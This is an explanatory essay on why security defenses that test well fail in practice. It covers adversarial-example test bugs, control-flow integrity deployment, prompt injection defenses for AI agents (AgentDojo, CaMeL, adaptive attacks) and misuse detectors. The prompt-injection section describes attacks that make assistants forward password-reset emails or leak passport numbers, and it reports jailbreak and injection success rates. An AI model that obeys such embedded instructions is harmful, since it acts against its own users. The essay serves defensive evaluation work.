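They also argued that the additional component was not fundamental to the method, and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini replied that the defense should have remained robust after the first correction if the component was unnecessary, which it didn't, and that the paper should have described the component if it was necessary. If the photograph company's engineers had built Sabre from the paper alone, they would have left out the rounding and built the version that fell to 0%.

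### Maintained libraries had an error too

The confusion over versions suggests that untidy research code is part of the problem, but widely used libraries have had errors too. Pintor and colleagues, including Carlini, found an error in the PGD attacks of four libraries that many research groups use to run their tests: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The most popular of these, CleverHans, had about 5,600 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

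PGD tries a long series of slightly different images. When the gradient is noisy, it may find an image that fools the model at step 20 but move to one that doesn't by step 50. The libraries returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier one had succeeded. The test then recorded the attack as a failure, which made the defense look stronger than it was.

How much this error matters depends on the defense. When the team repeated the original test of one defense with a very noisy gradient, PGD had found and discarded a successful image for 23% of the test images. It did the same for 33% of them against a defense that randomly shifts and distorts its inputs. The error made no difference for two models that the team included as examples of sound testing, because the attack on them improved steadily and its last image was also its best.

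The error can be fixed with a few lines of code that store the best image found so far. It was still present in four separately maintained projects with thousands of users, probably because an attack that is slightly too weak doesn't cause a crash or other visible failure that users would report. Researchers testing their own defense have little reason to complain when it scores well.

Maintained libraries do prevent some mistakes. Two of the other defenses that Pintor and colleagues examined had been tested with versions of PGD that left out the standard sign operation. Without it, each step was proportional to the gradient, which was so small that the attack hardly changed the input. Restoring the sign operation and making other corrections reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 1% for one defense and from 75% to 3% for the other.

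### Which errors better code would expose

Pintor and colleagues sorted the ways a gradient attack can fail into six kinds and wrote an automatic check for each.

| Fault in the attack | Check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Calculate it for a few images and look for zeros or errors | BPDA |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Compare the loss at 100 nearby points | Average over many random variations |
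| The attack discards a success | Look for successes at earlier steps | Return the best image |
| The attack stops too early | See whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defense | Look for images that fool a simplified model but not the real one | An attack on the complete defense |
| The attack gets stuck | Remove the bound and see whether it still fails | A different loss |

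The team tried the checks on seven defenses. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% when the team repeated the original tests, and between 0% and 9% after it corrected them. Simple checks would have flagged a problem in all seven cases. The results don't show how common such faults are, because the team mostly chose defenses whose tests were already known to be wrong.

Ordinary automated tests would expose some of these faults. One could run PGD on a toy model where the attack is known to succeed partway through, then check that it returns the successful image. Another could change a pixel slightly, measure how much the loss changes, and compare the result with the gradient the attack uses. This second test would probably have caught Sabre's misplaced wrapper, because the substituted gradient would not have matched the measured change.

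The same test would have missed the rounding problem. A tiny change to a pixel that gets rounded leaves the loss unchanged, so a gradient of zero is correct and the test would pass. Catching the problem takes knowledge of security testing, specifically that a correct gradient can still be useless for an attack. Someone who writes very tidy code may not know this.

Other failures involve no coding error. One defense compresses each image as a JPEG file, which can blur out an attacker's changes. Because compression has no usable gradient, its developers attacked the model without the compression step and then tried the resulting images on the complete defense. Pintor and colleagues repeated this approach on a version with an added layer that makes gradients misleading, and measured robust accuracy of 74%. When they instead used BPDA to attack the complete defense and aimed for images that the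 model would misclassify with high confidence, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

An automatic check can flag a case like this, but someone still has to design the better attack, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, even the strongest group of AI agents failed to break most of the real defenses. A defense that passes every check may still not be robust, because the checks only test for known kinds of failure.

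A warning can also leave a model's true robust accuracy unknown. Pintor and colleagues ran their checks on six newer models with measured robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even when it could change them without limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attack must have been getting stuck. The team calls these evaluations unreliable but did not find a stronger attack, so the true figures could be much lower or about the same.

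As an easy first test, the photograph company's engineers can rerun the paper's attack with no limit on the changes and see whether robust accuracy falls to zero. If it doesn't, they should not rely on the 60% until someone has repaired the attack. Even if it does, they still need someone who understands the defense to spend time trying to break it.

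## Control-flow integrity: compiler defenses from benchmark programs to large applications

Sabre looked strong because its test was faulty. A defense can also do well in a sound test and then have problems in large programs, because they do things the test programs never did. Control-flow integrity (CFI), which involves no machine learning, is an example.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) protects programs written in C and C++, where a memory-handling bug can let an attacker overwrite data that determines which code runs next. Abadi and colleagues proposed CFI in 2005. The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, works out in advance where each jump may lead and adds a check before the jump. If the program is about to go anywhere else, it stops.

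### A function pointer with two permitted targets

Suppose the photograph company's upload server chooses a decoder for each image:

```
void (*decode)(struct upload *);

if (is_jpeg(file))
    decode = decode_jpeg;
else
    decode = decode_png;

decode(file);
```

Here `decode` is a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of a function. The compiler cannot determine which decoder the last line will call, so the program reads the address from memory as it runs. A call made this way is an indirect call. If an attacker uses a bug elsewhere in the server to overwrite the address, the last line will run whatever code the attacker picked.

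With CFI, the compiler adds a check just before the last line. In effect:

if decode ∉ {decode_jpeg, decode_png}, stop

A compiler can find this set easily in eight lines of code. In a large program, one file may set the pointer and another may use it much later, and no compiler can always work out the exact set. Real implementations therefore approximate. Clang, the C and C++ compiler of the LLVM project, groups functions by signature, meaning the types of their inputs and output. As Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain, every function with the right signature then counts as a valid target. If the server also has a function `delete_upload` that takes the same input, the check will accept it:

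{decode_jpeg, decode_png} ⊂ {functions with the same signature} ⊂ {all functions}

A larger set of allowed call targets gives an attacker more options, but a set that is too small breaks the program. For example, the company might add support for a new image format through a plug-in that the server loads while running. The compiler did not process the plug-in when it built the server, so the plug-in's decoder is not in the set. The server stops at the first image in the new format, even though nobody has attacked it.

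Matching by signature causes false alarms too. C programmers sometimes write a function for one type of pointer and call it as if it took another. This usually works, but the signatures differ, so CFI stops the program. According to Houy and colleagues, CFI often breaks working software because of mismatches with the C standard or design decisions in old code.

Function returns need protection too, because a program reads return addresses from memory. One method keeps a second copy of these addresses, called a shadow stack, and stops the program if the copies differ. But suppose function A calls B, B calls C, and C hits an error that only A can handle. The program jumps straight back to A, leaving the return addresses for C and B above A's on the shadow stack. When A returns, a simple implementation will find a mismatch and stop a program that was working correctly.

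### Testing 12 implementations on awkward code

In *CONFIRM*, Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019) turned problems like these into a test suite. Over several years they had applied CFI tools to large software products, looked for functions that stopped working, and traced each failure to its cause. This took many hundreds of hours because programs often crashed long after the operation that had damaged them.

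They ended up with 20 features that occur in widely used software such as Chrome, Adobe Reader and PowerPoint. Dynamic linking, in which a program uses separately compiled libraries, causes the plug-in problem. With callbacks, a program gives the operating system a function pointer to call later, for instance when the user clicks, so the call comes from code that the CFI tool may be unable to change. Just-in-time compilers, which browsers and Java use, generate machine code while the program runs, and the new code may have no checks. The list also includes exceptions, which cause the shadow-stack problem, and threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time.

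The suite has 24 small programs, each built around one feature or a few related ones. A CFI implementation fully passes a test if the program still works and any simulated attack fails. Xu and colleagues tested 12 implementations and reported that 47% of the combinations of program and implementation were incompatible or insecure.

That figure combines two quite different outcomes, which their detailed counts make it possible to separate:

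| | Applicable tests | Program still worked | Worked and passed the security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI in the LLVM, Microsoft and GNU compilers | 79 | 79 (100%) | 43 (54%) |
| Six research prototypes | 122 | 87 (71%) | 64 (52%) |
| Total | 201 | 166 (83%) | 107 (53%) |

(The table counts LLVM separately on Windows and Linux. It counts πCFI, a prototype that the team ran in two configurations with the same compatibility results, only once.)

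The prototypes and the production compilers fully passed about the same share of tests, but the prototypes broke more than a quarter of their programs, while the compilers broke none. Compiler developers seem to have left out protection where it risked breaking working code. Xu and colleagues say this is partly why the three most widely deployed compiler versions all left return addresses unprotected in 2019. The photograph company could switch on one of these and probably keep its server running, but it would have to find out which jumps were still unchecked.

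In individual tests, MCFI and πCFI flagged legitimate callbacks as attacks and shut the program down. Only two prototypes, Reins and OFI, secured callbacks, and they more than doubled the time a callback took. PathArmor could handle a library loaded at run time, but loading, calling and unloading it took about 13 times as long as without protection. No implementation secured just-in-time code or passed the security check for threads.

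The 53% is not the share of real attacks that CFI stops. Every test counts equally, whether its feature occurs in all software or only in some, and the GNU version covers only one kind of indirect call by design. Bias is also possible, because members of the team had helped develop Reins and OFI, and OFI scored highest for secure operation. Xu and colleagues published the suite, so others can repeat the tests.

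The suite is only about 2,300 lines long, or fewer than 100 lines per program. A small test can therefore expose problems that usually appear in large software, if its designers already know which features to include. Large programs are harder to protect mainly because they use more of these features, often in code written by different teams and built with different compilers.

### What the earlier benchmarks left out

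Xu and colleagues surveyed how researchers had tested 54 CFI designs published between 2005 and 2019. Two thirds of the evaluations measured the slowdown on SPEC CPU, a collection of programs for comparing processors. It includes a file compressor and a chess program, which do a lot of calculation but have fairly simple control flow. A CFI tool can run all of SPEC without having to handle a callback from the operating system.

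Some newer papers added browsers or web servers, but 88% of the works surveyed covered three or fewer large applications. The samples stay small because compatibility problems make large programs hard to test. As a result, researchers tend to leave out the software most likely to reveal a problem.

SPEC may also be a poor predictor of how much CFI slows other programs. Xu and colleagues compared the slowdowns of CFI tools on each SPEC program with their slowdowns on the new suite. The average correlation was only 0.36, and the correlation was negative for 8 of the 19 SPEC programs. Each correlation used at most nine configurations, and the new suite isn't a realistic workload either, because it measures single operations in a loop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore doesn't establish how well SPEC predicts the slowdown in a real application.

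The problem goes beyond CFI. In *SoK*, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues (2019) examined 50 papers on software defenses from four leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015. They looked for 22 flaws, mostly in how researchers measured a defense's overhead, and found an average of five per paper. Only one paper had none. Their 2018 preprint was titled *Benchmarking Crimes*, after an older joke in the field, but they found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

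Eighty percent of the papers either did not report how much their measurements varied from run to run or were too vague to tell. Many researchers also ran only part of a benchmark suite without justifying the choice. A defense that slows down memory operations, for example, will appear to slow programs less if its developers leave out the SPEC program that uses memory most heavily.

Another flaw, measuring throughput on a server with spare capacity, would matter directly to the photograph company. Suppose its server normally uses 10% of the processor, and a defense doubles the work for each upload. The server still handles every upload on time, so a test that measures only uploads per second will show no slowdown. On a fully loaded server, the same defense would halve the number of uploads per second. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found this mistake in 16 of the 43 papers where it could occur.

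These defenses exist because stronger protection is too slow. Van der Kouwe and colleagues note that methods for building secure systems are already well established if speed doesn't matter. CFI accepts weaker protection in return for speed, so a wrong figure for its slowdown undermines the case for using it. The survey also found that 6 of 19 relevant papers had not tested for false alarms or missed attacks, although false alarms can crash a program.

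Researchers could fix much of this easily. Van der Kouwe and colleagues estimated that a few simple rules, such as reporting variation and loading the processor fully, would have raised the number of papers with no serious flaw from 8 to 22. However, the survey concentrates on performance, so it provides little evidence on whether the defenses stopped attacks. The sample includes the original papers on πCFI and PathArmor, but the results for each paper are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which flaws those two had.

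### What companies shipped

CFI has reached production systems. Microsoft added its version, Control Flow Guard, to its Windows compiler in 2015, and Android has used Clang's version since 2018 for its kernel and some other components. Houy and colleagues (2025) consider both integrations successful. They describe adoption on Linux as a struggle and support in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as limited.

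These products allow more jump targets than an exact list would, and some leave whole classes of jump unchecked. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Control Flow Guard handled function pointers and dynamic linking but protected return addresses only weakly. *Lessons Learned and Challenges of Deploying Control Flow Integrity in Complex Software* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) reports that Clang offers seven kinds of check, for different types of call and data conversion, and that Chrome on Linux uses two of them.

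Protection for returns depends partly on the processor. LLVM's developers removed Clang's shadow stack for the 64-bit processors in most PCs because it had a security problem they could not fix without slowing returns too much. They kept it for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most Android phones, and Android added support for it in 2019. That year, Microsoft introduced a shadow stack that relies on Intel hardware. Xu and colleagues could not yet test Intel's design and did not know whether it would handle exceptions and similar code.

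In *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel (2024) measured how widely CFI was used by searching compiled programs for the checks that a compiler inserts. They counted only program files from memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++. In Google's Android releases, the share of these files with checks on indirect calls rose from about 7% in Android 10 to 28.7% in Android 13, released in 2022. In Android 13, 31.6% of these files had a shadow stack.

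The count treats every file alike, so it probably understates the benefit if engineers protected the most exposed components first. Android's build system lets them choose, with one list of folders to compile with CFI by default and another of files and functions to leave out. Still, GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, did not have a higher share than Google's own releases. Its developers may have had other priorities, or CFI may be hard to extend even for people who care a lot about security.

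On Linux, Houy and Bartel found CFI checks in only 0.22% of Debian's files and 0.08% of Ubuntu's in 2022. The true share could be close to zero, because their detector also wrongly flagged 110 of about 81,000 files (roughly 0.14%) from older Linux releases that predate Clang's CFI. All the false matches were in kernel modules, and most of the supposed CFI files in the newer releases also belonged to the kernel.

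Houy and Bartel used Firefox as a known example of CFI when they checked the detector, but they say in another paper from the same year that Mozilla builds Firefox entirely without CFI. If that is correct, the detector's success on Firefox was another false match.

In *SoK*, an independent survey of shipped devices, Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) also found a lack of adoption and a large gap between CFI research and deployed systems. The Android figures stop in 2022, so Android's share may well have risen since.

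### Adding CFI to an existing program

Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits tried to add CFI to osquery, a Facebook program they knew well, so they could compare Clang's version of CFI with Microsoft's. They never made the comparison, and wrote instead about development costs and ease of use in *The Challenges of Deploying Security Mitigations* (2017).

Houy and Bartel got further with the Java Virtual Machine, the program that runs Java software. The open-source version they used has about 511,000 lines of code. They introduced Clang's seven kinds of check separately and used an exclusion list to stop the compiler from adding checks to files where they would break the program.

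The CFI build ran a standard set of Java benchmarks, but it was about 11.5% slower on average and its binary was 34% larger. Some types of check made the program faster when used alone. Clang's CFI requires link-time optimization across the whole program, which might explain the speedup if the comparison build didn't use it.

For Chromium, Houy and Bartel cite an overhead ranging from less than 1% to 15%, taken from Clang's documentation. The upper figure appears to refer to the size of the program file, not to a slowdown. Even so, the overheads of less than 1% in a browser and 11.5% in the Java Virtual Machine differ too much for the photograph company to assume that either applies to its own software. The overhead depends on how many indirect calls a program makes and which checks its engineers turn on.

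The company would have to build a test copy of its server with CFI and send it a large sample of ordinary uploads, including every format that a plug-in handles. If the server stops, its engineers can repair the code or exclude that source file from CFI. Excluding the file is quicker, but image decoders process data from strangers, and an engineer in a hurry might exclude the decoder that most needs protection.

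## Prompt injection defenses: from small test environments to deployed assistants

An attacker needs a memory bug to redirect a C program, but can redirect an AI assistant without one. A language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as a single sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the assistant act against its user.

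Suppose the photograph company gives its support staff an assistant that can read and send email. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, the stranger can get into an account, and the employee may see only an ordinary summary.

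Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to describe the threat to Google's Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They call the injection indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant. In a jailbreak, by contrast, users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

### Filters, training and fixed plans

The easiest defense to add is a filter, a separate classifier that reads incoming material and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Developers can also change the prompt, for instance by marking where untrusted text begins and ends or by repeating the user's request after it. Training the model to resist injections takes more work, because developers have to collect injections, pair each one with the right response, and train the model on the pairs.

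CaMeL, a design from 2025, leaves the model alone and limits what untrusted text can trigger. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Dana the total from Omar's latest invoice. A planning model, which sees only this request, writes a short program:

```
mail  = latest_email(sender="Omar")
total = extract(mail, "invoice total", type=number)
send_email(to="Dana", body=total)
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the total. A special interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the company's rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these checks take into account where the data came from.

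If Omar's email also contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger, the invoices aren't forwarded, because no line of the program does that. The attacker may still be able to make the second model return a false total. CaMeL also doesn't work well for a request such as "do what Omar's email asks", because the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. CFI involves a similar trade-off between security and compatibility.

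### AgentDojo, a simulated office

Many developers of these defenses test them in an environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built for AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools. It simulates four kinds of application, and each test pairs something a user wants with something an attacker wants:

| Application | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
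|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026), because the workspace grew to 560.

In the travel agency, for example, the user may want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive one in Paris. Ordinary code then compares the state of the simulated application before and after the run to check which bookings the agent made. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to score runs with a language model, since an injection that fools the agent might also fool the scoring model.

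AgentDojo measures the attack success rate and two kinds of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. In 2024, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8%.

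AgentDojo's inbox holds invented messages, and the benchmark's first version gave the agent at most about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of data per task. A deployed assistant may work with an inbox that holds years of real mail. The company using it can also add safeguards around the model, such as requiring an employee to approve payments.

The AgentDojo benchmark has no user to answer an agent's questions, which can distort the results. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The paper then used a prompt that told the agent to act without asking for clarification, to test whether it resisted injections. In a real office, the agent's hesitation might be useful protection or just an annoyance.

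AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, which are the same for every defense. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that, for any given attack, it is easy to build a weak defense that stops it, and they intended other researchers to add adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues point out that many evaluations have used only the fixed ones.

### Errors in the tests and attempts at better ones

Faults in the benchmark's code cause some of the problems. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. No agent could complete such a task, however well it resisted the attack. They also found a check that failed an agent for sending a second message, even if it had sent the right one. After the team fixed these faults, an undefended agent's utility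 under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

A rival benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a worse fault. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The fault had made agents look more vulnerable than they were, unlike Sabre's coding errors, which inflated a defense's results.

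It is harder to fix a benchmark whose attacks are too weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built the Sanitizer, a simple defense in which a language model rewrites everything a tool returns and leaves out suspicious instructions. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to 0%. When the team tried progressively stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, 30% succeeded against the Sanitizer and 76% against PromptArmor, a rival filter whose developers had reported a 0.47% attack success rate across AgentDojo. A determined attacker would probably succeed against the Sanitizer more than 30% of the time, because its own developers ran the last stage of attacks and allowed only ten rounds of improvement.

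Newer models can make an old benchmark useless for comparing defenses. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that on a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defense. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 7.5% with PromptArmor, and 20% with MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 cases, so the gap between MELON and no defense may be a single case.

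*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that template attacks create a false sense of security. One response is AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) describes as a more realistic environment with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties. Real emails are full of instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow, such as how to confirm an appointment, so a defense that ignores every embedded instruction could do well against AgentDojo's attacks but fail at routine tasks.

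*AutoDojo* (2026) focuses on stronger attacks and uses a language model to work out why an injection failed. However, it drops AgentDojo's workspace tasks because the documents were so long that the tested agents completed none of the tasks. The workspace makes up more than half of the current AgentDojo and is the part most like the company's support office, so leaving it out makes the test less realistic.

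### Twelve defenses tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of whether defenses hold up against attackers who adapt to them. The researchers attacked 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

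The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo. Seven can be wrapped around an existing model, and the table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Standard attack" means AgentDojo's fixed template, and "adaptive attack" means an automated search that could try up to 800 injections per case.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
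| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every standard attack but failed against most of the adaptive ones. The model, applications and scoring stayed the same, so the entire difference is due to the weakness of the standard attacks. Weak testing also accounts for nearly all of the drop in protection for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96%.

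Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped even against the standard attack. Suppose a developer had tested Spotlighting on another model and claimed a 0% attack success rate. Moving it to Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise the rate to 28%, a failure of the system link, and the adaptive attack would raise it to 99%, a failure of the attacker link. Prompt Sandwiching and Protect AI had intermediate results, stopping roughly a third and a half of the standard attacks, respectively. Model Armor is a commercial Google service, so the problem isn't confined to prototypes.

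With GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded, even with no defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Any defense tested on that model with the standard attack would have shown a 0% attack success rate. When testing any paper's artifact, the company should first run the attack on the undefended model, which would have revealed the problem here.

The other four defenses did no better on other benchmarks. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Attacks on StruQ also succeeded every time, and attacks on Data Sentinel redirected the model with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

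More than 500 people also joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the automated search attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the photograph company might lack. The search could use the agent's responses and, for filters, their confidence scores. When it succeeded, it typically took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and defense. Knowing the defense also helped, raising the search's success rate against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%. A company could make such a search harder by limiting suspicious messages, but an attacker can practice on a copy of any publicly available defense.

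Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their re-test because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan doesn't depend on untrusted text. This is reasonable, though five of CaMeL's ten developers also worked on the re-test. Nasr's team recommends testing such designs on tasks where an attack could work.

### What Google and Anthropic measured

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections that had worked before. Shi and colleagues then tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that stopping there would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

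The best attack designed against Gemini 2.5 itself stole a passport number through a calendar invitation in 94.6% of tests and through an email in 53.6%. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar, which may explain some of that gap. The 1,799 prompts used other tools and other kinds of private data, so the jump from 18% to 94.6% isn't due only to a better attack. Even so, the first test was far too weak, since an attack can work almost every time against the trained model.

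Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information reduced the success rate of the calendar attack to 6.2%. But the warning could hinder a user who wants to give a travel agent a passport number. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is too closely fitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needs just one extra action. They tested the model without the further safeguards in Google's product.

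Anthropic published figures with and without such safeguards in a post about its browser extension. An internal attacker tried combinations of known techniques, with 100 attempts per test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Testing the bare model would have made the product with the improved safeguards look almost six times as vulnerable as it was.

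These are rates for individual attacks, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks almost always fail on some test cases and succeed quickly on others. The rate after many attempts is more useful for the photograph company because it accepts email from anyone.

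The kind of product matters at least as much. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that clicks through web pages.

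The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on its browser agents across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of a little over 2%. Anthropic also sells the model, and fixed scenarios can become outdated. In a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to the same article, OpenAI, which also makes browsing agents, admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

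*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes an earlier public competition that compared models from several companies. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) led an agent to break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat.

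The organizers modelled the scenarios on real deployments, but the tools were simulated and the models are now old. The competition therefore thoroughly tested whether attackers could get past the models, but it didn't measure how often they could steal from a particular company's customers. A model's general ability had little connection to its resistance to attack. Opus 5's results don't necessarily contradict this, since developers now train and test specifically for prompt injection.

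Neither this competition nor the re-test by Nasr and colleagues tested the same defense in both a test environment and a working product, so we cannot say how many points each of the 12 defenses would lose or gain in deployment. Weak tests are enough to explain most of their measured failure, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the product can also raise or lower the result substantially.

### What CaMeL costs

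CaMeL's protection has held up well so far, but assistants that use it have trouble completing tasks. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a lighter-weight design for small models, reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. On the newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, the lowest rate of any defense tested.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 83% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defense, while CaMeL's published figure was 54%. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the two numbers come from different runs. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. The filters PIGuard and Protect AI each cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate from 74% to 39%. A support team would probably switch off a defense that made its assistant fail at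 half the tasks it used to complete.

CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. An undefended agent took roughly 11 to 14 seconds, an estimate based on the threefold delay reported for AttriGuard's own defense. Companies often pay by the token, and the small models in *CapLite* used 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL, compared with 28,000 without a defense.

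Costs can rise further when an agent works with screenshots. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer. Running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts per task, cost $5.40, or about 32 cents per task. A version with one extra consistency check cost $11.57.

The engineering work is harder to estimate. In the invoice example, the planning model has to know what `latest_email` returns before it has seen any email, whereas an ordinary agent can work this out from the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions lacked this information. The extension therefore adds a full description of every tool's output, which the paper calls a modest, one-time job.

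Someone at the photograph company would have to document each internal tool, update the description whenever the tool changed, and write the rules on which data may go where. This work may well be modest for AgentDojo's 74 tools, but it would be greater for company code, in which Savenkov found few explanatory comments.

CaMeL's losses therefore come mainly from the system link, while the filters and trained models lose more at the attacker link. A stronger test would not solve CaMeL's slowness or the lack of documentation for the company's tools. CaMeL is easiest to justify for requests with predictable steps and serious consequences, such as paying an invoice or changing a customer's address.

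## Misuse detectors: from prototype to live AI service

Filters and CaMeL protect an assistant's user from strangers, but sometimes the user is the attacker. A user might ask a public chatbot for help breaking into a network or making a chemical weapon, then try a jailbreak when the model refuses. Companies that run such chatbots use misuse detectors, which scan requests or answers and flag the dangerous ones.

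Google and Anthropic have both published research on misuse detectors and described how they prepared them for their own services. Much of that preparation concerned harmless requests, because a live service receives far more of them than attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a test with 10,000 of each, it raises 9,900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct.

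Now suppose that only one request in 10,000 is an attack. For every 10,000 requests, the detector raises on average 0.99 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones. That makes about 101 alarms, of which one is real. In symbols, if b is the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), t is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags:

share of alarms that are real = tb / (tb + f(1 − b)) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999) ≈ 1%

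Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For that share to reach half, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an illustration, but the problem exists wherever attacks are rare. How much it matters depends on what an alarm does. A service that refuses every flagged request turns away 100 harmless users for each attacker it stops, but 101 alarms per 10,000 requests may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check.

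### How a probe scores a long prompt

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Having a second, equally capable model check everything could double the amount of computation.
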